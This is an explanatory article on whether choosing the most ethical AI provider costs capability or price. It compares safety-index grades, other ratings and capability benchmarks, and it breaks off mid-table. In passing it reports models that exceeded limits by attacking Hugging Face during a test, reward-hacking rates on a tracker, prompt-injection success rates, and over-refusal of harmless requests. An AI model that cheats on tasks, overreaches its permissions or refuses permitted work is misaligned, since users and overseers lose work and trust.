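# Paying for the most ethical AI provider: whether it costs capability and whether it changes developers

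## What does it mean to pay for the most ethical AI provider?

Paying for the most ethical AI provider is a form of ethical consumption. A person or firm chooses an AI service partly by the conduct of the company that sells it, much as some shoppers choose coffee or clothing by how the seller treats growers and workers. The buyer may only want to avoid funding conduct they dislike, or may hope that enough such purchases will change how AI companies behave. In either case, the company they approve of may sell a worse or more expensive product.

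An AI provider sells access to large AI models, which are programs that can answer questions, write software or operate a computer after being trained on huge quantities of text, images and code. The developer is the company that trains the model. The main companies are both developer and provider, although the big cloud computing companies also resell models that others developed.

### The developers and how they earn money

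In the *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, an expert panel grades the safety practices of nine developers. Five are American-owned: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI, or SpaceXAI (Grok). Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

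Individuals mostly use these companies' models through a chatbot with a free version and a monthly subscription. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI*, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, and almost 100 million of them, roughly one in twelve, paid $8 a month or more. OpenAI has also earned money from the rest since February 2026, when it began selling adverts in ChatGPT. Anthropic has ruled out adverts, arguing that they could distort Claude's answers and reward addictive products.

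Programmers and firms more often connect their own software to the model and pay for the number of tokens they use. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* describes tokens as the small units of text, code or images that a model reads and writes. Usage-based payment brings in most of Anthropic's revenue. The company's prospectus, which it published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, also shows its reliance on large accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports more than 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year each, with the five largest supplying about a quarter of revenue. OpenAI, too, now earns most of its revenue from businesses, according to its president, Greg Brockman, cited in the Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Governments, including their armed forces, are also customers.

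In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion and Anthropic's was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. The gap is partly due to accounting, because Anthropic counts all sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI excludes the partners' share. Unlike both companies, Google, Meta and Alibaba can fund AI from large older businesses.

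A customer who leaves Gemini or Grok for Claude still sends some money to the makers of Gemini and Grok, because Google and SpaceXAI are among Anthropic's suppliers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* calculates that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure equalled 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has committed about $114.5 billion to Google over the coming years, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. It has also agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

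### Capability, benchmarks and frontier models

Capability is how well a model performs tasks. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that every model is given and scored on in the same way. Some benchmarks consist of exam questions or short programming problems, and others of jobs that would take a person hours or days. Fletcher and Khan (2026) point out in *Pathways to AGI* that benchmarks typically reward performance on well-specified tasks, whereas a lot of human competence shows when goals conflict, information is missing and nobody has said which norms apply. A benchmark score is therefore better evidence for buyers whose work resembles the benchmark's tasks.

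A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model can lose this status within months as better ones are released. For many purchases this hardly matters. Someone who wants help writing letters may notice no difference between a frontier model and one a year older, but a firm that hands over a whole software project probably will.

### What buyers mean by "ethical"

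For many people who work on AI safety, the main question is whether a developer's models could cause a catastrophe, either by helping someone build a biological weapon or attack critical computer systems, or by escaping human control. Developers say they take these risks seriously. Anthropic's prospectus lists cyberattacks, biological weapons and highly autonomous AI systems among the dangers. A buyer with this concern looks at what a developer tests for before release and what it does when a test goes badly.

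Other buyers care about how a chatbot affects its users, including whether it gives dangerous medical advice, flatters people in distress or keeps children talking for hours. A related concern is privacy, which includes what the company stores, who can read it and whether it trains later models on it. Privacy can conflict with preventing misuse, because a provider that watches for criminals has to look at what its customers type. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counts data-retention issues with Fable, an Anthropic model, among the company's third-quarter troubles.

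Some buyers object to any military or police customer, and others only to particular uses such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Some look at political donations by the company or its executives and at its lobbying over AI law. Consent for training data matters most to writers, artists and programmers, whose work developers have often copied without asking. Labour concerns include both the people who label data and screen disturbing material, often for low pay, and those whose jobs the product may replace. Another concern is the electricity and water that data centres consume.

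A company can do well on one of these and badly on another, and Anthropic is the clearest case. The panel for the July 2026 AI Safety Index gave it the highest overall grade but also criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many civilians. Yet Anthropic had also refused to relax its restrictions on military use, which led to a contracting dispute with the US government and a court fight, according to the commentary *Two Anthropics*. AllMind AI's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California held in August 2026 that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated by designating the company a supply-chain risk. A pacifist and a buyer who only wants limits on weapons could judge this record in opposite ways. Anthropic's record on training data is poorer. In August 2026 it made a first payment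 of $450 million to settle the Bartz case, which authors had brought over its copying of their books.

Which provider is "the most ethical" depends on which harms the buyer counts and how much weight each gets. A buyer who relies on an overall grade accepts the weighting behind it. The AI Safety Index mostly concerns safety and governance, and a buyer who cares above all about authors' consent or water use could reasonably rank the same nine companies differently.

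The most important distinction for the economics is between product safety, which protects the customer from harm by the product, and external risk, which falls on people other than the buyer and the seller. Customers have a private reason to pay for product safety. A bank wants a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software by itself) that will not delete its records or leak its clients' data, and will pay for one even if nobody at the bank cares about ethics. But if a stranger uses the same model to design a pathogen, the bank's share of the harm is no larger than anyone else's, and buying elsewhere would lower that risk only slightly, if at all. Strong sales of a product that customers consider safe are therefore weak evidence that customers will pay to reduce external risk.

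Some failures can harm both the customer and other people. An agent that exceeds its instructions may damage its owner's files or break into another company's servers, so a developer that trains it to stay within bounds to protect customers also gives other people some protection. Customers themselves benefit much less from a developer's ethical choices about military use, political spending and consent, so a buyer who pays extra for those is paying almost entirely for other people's sake.

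### The buyer's options

The obvious option is to pay whichever developer comes out best on the buyer's own criteria. For individuals in the United States, that could well be an unusual choice. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. The buyer can instead pay a rival because it costs less or does something the preferred provider does not. Firms often send simple work to a cheap model and hard work to an expensive one, so they rarely have to use one provider for everything.

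Most people who use AI daily do so free of charge, Parekh (2026) notes in his newsletter, *AI*. Whether using a free tier withholds support from the company depends on how it earns money. Free users who see adverts bring in revenue, while those who don't cost the provider money, although a large number of users may still help it raise money from investors.

Somebody with a powerful enough computer can also run a model at home if the developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine what the model does. Conversations then stay on the machine, and the developer gets no payment. Few options protect privacy better, but published weights make catastrophic risk harder to manage, because the developer cannot recall them or see what people do with them. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral have all published weights. The index's reviewers told all four to publish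 a full safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

Finally, a buyer can use no AI at all. This is the only option that supports none of the nine, and it suits people who think the whole industry is doing harm. They give up whatever the tools would have done for them. Employees whose firm has already chosen a provider may not have this option.

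### How careful developers came to sell frontier models

A buyer worried about catastrophic risk can address the worry by paying for a frontier model, which is a little odd but is explained by how the companies began. OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, and it added a profit-making arm in 2019 because the computing cost more than donors would give. In 2021 a group of its researchers, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic with safety as its stated purpose.

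Several of them had worked on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more computation and data. If that is right, staying near the frontier depends largely on money. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that a safety organisation should want to be there because many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers limited to small models could not study those dangers or test those methods. Anthropic conceded that safety research on large models might speed up the spread of dangerous technology, but that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers working on systems far behind everyone else's. It was cautious at first. It trained Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for research, and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best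 public models had narrowed.

Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) make the argument for commerce more explicitly in *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character it wants its models to have. They call the company's position "a calculated bet". If powerful AI is coming regardless, they write, it is "better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to cede that ground" to less careful developers. Sales matter because "commercial success allows us to do research on frontier models" and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. The hope that a careful company's success will lead its rivals to take more care is called the race to the top. A customer who accepts this argument can see a subscription as a small contribution to the bet.

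The bet works only if powerful AI is coming anyway, the careful company doesn't hasten it much by competing, and the company stays careful once its income depends on keeping up. Critics challenge the last condition most strongly. *Two Anthropics* argues that the mission requires frontier capability, but that commercial scale increasingly puts the mission in conflict with revenue, customers and geopolitical competition. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as playing down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) emphasizes the company's admission that it cannot assure investors it will achieve its purpose. That admission is weak evidence, since companies fill prospectuses with disclaimers to protect themselves from lawsuits.

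Anthropic's legal form offers some protection, though how much is open to dispute. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders, and by Mowshowitz's reading they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Customers are therefore relying to a considerable degree on the founders' judgement.

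### Four reasons an ethical provider might lag

If a buyer's preferred provider sells a weaker model, its ethics may not be the reason. The company may have less money or fewer chips than its competitors, or it may have chosen the wrong research direction. Mistral, for example, came last in the AI Safety Index, so excessive caution would be an unlikely explanation if its models trailed.

A second possibility is that safety training itself weakens the model, a loss researchers call the alignment tax, or safety tax. Customers are more likely to meet a related problem, over-refusal, in which a model turns down a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For example, a nurse who asks about a lethal dose might get a lecture instead of an answer. Askell and colleagues treat this as a real harm and write that an unhelpful answer is never trivially safe. Comparing rival products can't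 show how large the alignment tax is, because a careful developer with more computing power could lose a lot of capability to safety training and still match its rivals. Measuring the tax requires comparing the same model with and without the safety training.

Caution can also delay a model's release. Release lag is the time that caution keeps a model from customers after it is ready to sell, and Claude in 2022 is an early example. The model may be as good as any rival's, but in a fast-moving market a late model can look to customers like a less capable one. Caution can also delay training. The Indian Express found in Anthropic's prospectus that the company had put off training a powerful new model over security concerns. Comparing finished models with their release dates would miss that delay.

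The remaining possibility is that ethical limits on training data make a model less capable. A developer that uses only material that is free for anyone to use, or whose owners have agreed, has less data to train on and may have to pay for some of it. The Bartz settlement shows that Anthropic did not work under that restriction, so Claude's place near the frontier doesn't show how much capability a developer would lose by adopting it.

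## Can a buyer tell which provider is the most ethical?

A buyer can tell only roughly which provider is the most ethical. Published ratings agree fairly well on which developers do badly, but which one ranks first depends on what the raters measure, and raters can't see much of the conduct that buyers care about. The AI Safety Index is a good place to start because it covers all nine developers and its publisher releases the evidence behind the grades.

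### How the panel graded nine companies

For the Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute chose companies mainly by their standing on Arena, a public leaderboard of AI models, and included at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. Most of the evidence came from documents the companies had published, supplemented by news reports and outside benchmark results. The institute also sent out a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

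The indicators fall into six domains. Risk assessment covers a company's tests for dangerous capabilities and whether outsiders check them. Current harms covers safety benchmarks, privacy, military use and the record of serious incidents. The safety frameworks domain covers published policies, and existential safety covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and accountability includes the company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers. Information sharing includes what a company discloses about its models and how it lobbies on safety law.

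Seven reviewers, mostly professors, gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute set no weights for the evidence within a domain, so one reviewer could judge current harms mainly on benchmarks and another mainly on lawsuits. It converted the grades to numbers on the American scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

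| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
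| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 that earns a C+, and the institute's own text calls it a C+ in one place.

The top of the table has been steadier than the middle. Fortune (2025) reports that the same three companies led the Winter 2025 edition, followed by xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Half a year later, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

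### Changing the weights

A buyer who cares most about harm that AI is already doing might give current harms half the total weight and each of the other five domains a tenth. The letter grades are enough to try this, with a B- worth 2.7, a C+ 2.3, a C- 1.7, a D+ 1.3 and a D- 0.7. Meta's grades add up to 6.3, so with equal weights it scores 6.3 ÷ 6 = 1.05. Its grade for current harms is a D-, so the new weights lower its score to (0.5 × 0.7) + (0.1 × 5.6) = 0.91. Alibaba has a much better grade for current harms, so it rises from 0.68 to 1.09 and passes Meta.

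| Company | Equal weights | Place | Half on current harms | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 1 | 2.61 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2 | 2.06 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 3 | 1.97 | 3 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 4 | 0.91 | 6 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 5 | 1.09 | 4 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 6 | 1.02 | 5 |
| xAI | 0.45 | 7 | 0.27 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 8 | 0.42 | 7 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 9 | 0.07 | 9 |

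So the order does change, though only below third place. Meta falls behind both Alibaba and Z.ai, and DeepSeek overtakes xAI.

The equal-weight figures are lower than the published scores because the institute appears to round its letters down. Rounding also puts Alibaba ahead of Z.ai in these figures, while the published scores put Z.ai ahead by 0.01. That difference is too small to justify choosing one over the other. If one of the seven reviewers had moved a company by a full letter in a single domain, its overall score would have shifted by at least 0.02. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI is more robust, since closing it would take a change of more than one step on the letter scale (for example, from C to C+) in every domain.

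No company has a higher letter grade than Anthropic in any domain, so Anthropic is first or tied for first however a buyer weights the grades. But OpenAI has a higher unrounded score on risk assessment, so a buyer who cared almost only about that domain would pick OpenAI.

Reweighting the domain grades cannot help a pacifist, however, because military use is one of nine indicators within current harms, and the reviewers graded whole domains. According to the institute, they explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, so the grades don't compare the nine companies on it. None of the 37 indicators covers authors' consent, the pay of data workers or water use.

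### Objections to the index

Five of the six domains mostly grade what companies do and disclose. The sixth, current harms, mainly grades results and makes up a sixth of the overall score. The institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. It also says that a company with poor practices is hard to tell from one that does not disclose its good practices.

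The four companies that did not answer the survey, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, hold the bottom four places. Not answering may have lowered their scores, since taking part is itself an indicator and the answers gave reviewers information that was not public. But reviewers could judge benchmarks and reported incidents without the companies' help. xAI and Mistral still failed on those, while Alibaba scored higher than Meta, which had answered.

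Mistral instead told the news agency AFP that the index's framework did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral publishes its weights, and some safeguards only make sense for a company that controls access to its model. But Alibaba and Z.ai also publish weights, and both got more than twice Mistral's score. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that his staff had contacted Mistral many times.

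It still makes sense to grade practices, because catastrophes are rare and a company that has never had one may just have been lucky. Health inspectors check restaurant kitchens for much the same reason, rather than waiting for customers to fall ill. The index is somewhat weaker evidence than a health inspection, though, because its reviewers mostly read companies' own accounts of their practices.

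Some readers will distrust the publisher, the Future of Life Institute, because it campaigns on AI risk and says it wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe. A company that thinks such a ban is a mistake therefore loses credit for its opinion. The institute replies that independent experts without conflicts of interest assigned the grades. That is only a partial answer, since the institute chose the experts, the indicators and the evidence, and one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. A better answer is that dropping existential safety, the domain closest to the institute's cause, leaves the order of all nine companies unchanged.

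The panel may also grade harshly. Its best overall grade was a C+, and one reviewer, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Grading every company equally harshly would not change the ranking, but the reviewers graded against absolute standards, and even the top-ranked company falls well short of them. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds that a strong governance grade doesn't show how a model will behave or resist attack in a particular firm's systems.

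The index is also out of date. Its evidence stops on 3 June 2026, and developers disclosed several serious incidents between July and September. In July OpenAI said that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models had been trying to solve a hacking challenge that OpenAI set them in testing, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Weeks earlier the panel had rated OpenAI the best of the nine at risk assessment. Other developers also disclosed incidents that summer, so it's unclear whether the news would have changed the order. The index comes out twice a year and can cover these incidents in its next edition, but a buyer who signs a contract before then has to follow the news.

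### Where other ratings disagree

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they tell the public about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that IBM came first in the 2025 edition with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were in the middle. The average fell from 58 to 40 in a year, though the researchers also changed the criteria and added companies.

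Anthropic's middling result differs from its B+ for information sharing, the best grade anywhere in the AI Safety Index, because the two ratings cover different information. The AI Safety Index credits Anthropic with publishing the standing instructions it gives Claude and a description of how it wants Claude to behave. The Stanford researchers ask more about training data, computing power and what happens after release. A novelist who wants to know whether a developer used her books would learn more from the Stanford rating, and she would have no reason to put Anthropic first.

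SaferAI, a French non-profit, rates only developers' safety frameworks. In July 2025 it scored them on 65 criteria, where 0% meant that a framework did not mention a principle and 100% meant exemplary practice, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic led OpenAI by only two percentage points, and Meta ranked above Google, whereas the AI Safety Index ranked Google above Meta a year later. Agreement between the two ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI.

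Tests of the models themselves give different results again. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in late 2026. The tracker covers 17 benchmarks, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model cheats to complete a task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, two of Anthropic's models in 4.1%, and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Another benchmark measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Two Google models did best on this benchmark, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time when allowed up to 15 attempts.

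OpenAI leads on one test and Google on the other, with Anthropic close behind both times. Results also vary between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, but Gray Swan found a rate of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. A firm about to give an agent access to its files should care more about that difference than about Google's overall grade of C.

A parent would want a ranking on child safety, which the index does not grade separately, but its reviewers' comments on current harms give some idea of what one would contain. They criticised xAI over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of minors. They also criticised Meta over children's safety and chatbots that acted as sexual companions, so its fourth place overall would not reassure a parent. The reviewers also noted lawsuits that blame OpenAI's and Google's chatbots for suicides or self-harm.

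The ratings are fairly good grounds for avoiding xAI, which did badly in all of them, but weaker grounds for choosing among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic comes first most often when raters examine policies and governance, so it is a reasonable choice for a buyer who wants to reward those.

### Safety as a credence good

After a month with a chatbot, a customer knows whether it writes well but not whether the developer properly tested whether it could help with biological weapons, and more use won't help them find out. Economists call a product or service a credence good when buyers cannot verify its quality even after using it. Car repairs are a common example, because a driver whose car now runs well may still not know whether it needed the new part.

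Buyers can judge product safety only in part. A bank will notice if an agent deletes its records, and it can change supplier. Privacy is harder to judge, since a user may never learn who has read their conversations. External risk is harder still, because the harm may never happen, or may happen to strangers with nothing to connect it to a particular model. Even the seller may not know how its model was used, and a subscriber is unlikely to know more. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, recounts that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the strike on the school in Minab, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the company's system.

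The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that when buyers can't judge quality, bad products can drive out good ones. His example was used cars. Here is the same argument applied to chatbots, with invented prices. Suppose half the providers are careful and half are careless. A careful service costs $26 a month to supply and a careless one $16. Customers would pay $30 for a service they knew to be careful and $20 for one they knew to be careless, so if they could tell the difference, both kinds would sell at a profit. Since they can't, they offer the average, $25. Careful providers now lose a dollar a month on every subscription, so they leave the market or stop being careful. Customers eventually realize that only careless services remain and pay $20, although they were willing to pay $4 more for careful service than it cost to supply.

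The real market is less bleak than this. It has only a few large providers, and journalists, former employees and public incidents reveal something about each of them. Some founders care about safety for its own sake and may accept lower profits. Guarantees can also help. Used-car dealers can win trust with them because the buyer soon finds out whether the car works, and a provider can offer a similar guarantee against lost records. But refunding the customer doesn't remedy external risk, because the harm falls on other people.

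Akerlof's argument also applies only if buyers would pay more for care they could recognise. If they would, it suggests that companies will put their effort into the kinds of care that outsiders can see. Ratings could make this worse, because a well-written framework can earn a good grade whether or not staff follow it when a launch is late. One of the index's reviewers warned of "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their products as safer even though the differences are marginal for the largest risks.

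### What an audit would have to show

A certificate informs buyers only if a careless developer would fail to get it. An auditor would therefore have to judge whether a company's policy is adequate, as well as whether the company follows it. Anthropic's framework provides for outside checks that the company has followed its procedures, which is more than most rivals offer. But Anthropic and three other developers have weakened their pledges to pause, and a weaker policy is easier to follow. Judging adequacy is difficult while most frameworks lack measurable thresholds.

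The auditor also needs to be independent. The reviewers found that almost no company obtains a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, and other companies disclose little about whether testers may publish what they find. Payment alone doesn't necessarily discredit an audit, since companies also pay their financial auditors. It becomes a serious problem if the developer can also pick a lenient auditor or suppress a bad result.

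An audit that begins at public release also misses whatever a model does before then, and the attack on Hugging Face happened before release. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing finished only after a period of broad use within the company. The certificate should also name a particular model and expire when the developer replaces that model, because Gemini's results show that one model's score may be a poor guide to another's, even from the same company.

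Even a well-designed audit depends on tests that work. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their use of outside evaluators, but Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports many open questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. The tracker found, for example, that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. A model could pass a short test but fail against someone who keeps trying for several hours, so a certificate should state how much effort the testers put into breaking the safeguards.

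Some of this may soon be compulsory. Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that requires independent audits, though the index's panel cautioned that such rules will matter only if regulators enforce them rigorously. eWeek advises firms to ask a provider for its current test results, any independent results, its incident-handling procedures and an explanation of any change to its safety commitments. A customer spending millions of dollars a year has a fair chance of getting answers, but someone paying $20 a month will have to rely on the published ratings.

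## Do the highest-rated developers trail on capability or price?

The developers with the best safety ratings do not trail on capability. In November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which hold the top three places in the AI Safety Index, also had the three highest-scoring models on a leading capability measure. They do less well on price. Anthropic's best models have usually cost more to run than OpenAI's for similar results, and some of the cheapest models come from companies with poor safety grades.

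### Nine companies on one scale

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines nine benchmarks into a score it calls the Intelligence Index. Office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning each make up a quarter of the score. In the main office test, a model works on tasks from a simulated business project that lasts several weeks and has thousands of source files. In one of the coding tests, the model changes real open-source software, and its grade depends on whether the software's maintainers would accept the change.

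The table puts each company's safety score beside its best result on version 5 of the index, between 27 October and 17 November 2026.

| Company | Safety score | Best model | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Muse Wonder Full | 50 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | GLM-5.3 | 32 |
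| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Qwen series | 50 or less in October |
| xAI | 0.65 | Grok series | 50 or less in October |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Open-weight models | 32 or less in October |

PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* gives Anthropic's score, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's and Google's. Meta's score of 50 is calculated from Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), which put Muse Wonder Full nine points behind Carbon when Carbon scored 59.

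The rest come from the results Artificial Analysis (2026) published when it launched version 5 in October. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash tied for the best score among models whose weights were already public, so Mistral's open models cannot have scored higher. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50, so Alibaba's and xAI's models scored 50 at most. Alibaba's best score may have risen since then, because its new Qwen4 Max joined the public leaderboards in November.

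A buyer who leaves DeepSeek or Z.ai for Anthropic therefore gets a more capable model from a company with a better safety grade. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, scored 36 in October, four points above the best model from either Chinese company.

The differences among the top three are smaller than they look. Customers can choose how much effort a model puts into a task, and more effort costs more. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, at ten times the cost. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads only at its highest setting. One step below that, it ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, as Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

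The marking may also be biased. Artificial Analysis uses models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to judge the main office test, and a model might favour answers written in its own style. Drawing judges from all three companies is meant to reduce that risk, but it would not help Meta or Mistral if the judges preferred similar styles. The test carries 15% of the weight, so favouritism would have to shift its scores by two-thirds of their full range to explain Google's ten-point lead over Meta, which is hard to believe. AI models also help to mark some of the other tests, though automatic checks decide most of the coding and science results.

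### How often the lead changes hands

The order of the top three is recent and may not last, since the lead passed from one company to another at least three times between January and November 2026. OpenAI led in January with 50 points on version 4 of the index, ahead of Anthropic with 49 and Google with 48, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*. Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was first by August, with 63 points on a later revision. Google took the lead in the autumn, when Gemini 4 Carbon beat Claude Opus 5.5 by one point, and Anthropic regained it in November with Fable 5.2.

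A change in the tests can affect rankings as much as a new model. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.1 five points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. On version 5, which has harder science and coding tests, Fable 5.1 trailed by eight points, 49 to 57. Anthropic stayed first only because another of its models, Opus 5.5, did well on the new tests.

The gap between the top and the bottom of the table also depends on the version. In July, Artificial Analysis found that xAI, Meta, Z.ai and the Chinese company Moonshot AI had all come within ten points of first place. By October, Z.ai was 26 points behind, partly because the leaders had newer models and partly because the tests were harder. The change of version alone widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12.

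Some lower-rated companies are at or near the top in particular kinds of work. In October, Meta's Muse Wonder Full led a test of questions about long professional documents. On a benchmark of office tasks, Artificial Analysis rates Claude Opus 5.5 at 1,866, Muse Wonder Full at 1,857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1,856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so Anthropic and Meta are level for a firm that mostly produces reports and spreadsheets.

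The companies are even closer in ordinary conversation. The Arena leaderboard rates models by having people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. The Chinese technology site ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) gives the ratings for 16 to 22 November: 1,527 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,511 for Muse Wonder, 1,506 for Claude Opus 5.5, 1,484 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and 1,482 for GLM-5.3. OpenAI had no model in the top ten.

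These are Elo ratings, so a model rated D points above another has an expected vote share of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400)). Carbon's 21-point lead over Opus 5.5 works out at 53% of the votes, and its 45-point lead over GLM-5.3 at only 56%. Someone who mainly wants a chatbot to answer everyday questions would notice little difference between Google, Anthropic and a company with a D- for safety. The big gaps in the Intelligence Index matter to people who give models long, difficult jobs.

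### Working out the rank correlation

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, take the difference d between each company's two ranks, square the differences and add them up. For n companies the correlation is then

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)].

Six companies have exact scores in the table. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta rank first to fourth on both safety and capability, so their rank differences are zero. Z.ai is fifth and DeepSeek sixth on safety, but they tie on capability, so each gets the average rank of 5.5, half a place from its safety rank. The squared differences add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 0.5) ÷ (6 × 35) = 0.99.

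Extending this to all nine companies requires an assumption about those for which we have only an upper limit on capability. One possible assumption is that Alibaba and xAI share fifth and sixth place on capability, between Meta and the pair at 32, and that Mistral is last.

| Company | Safety rank | Capability rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
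| Google DeepMind | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 5 | 7.5 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
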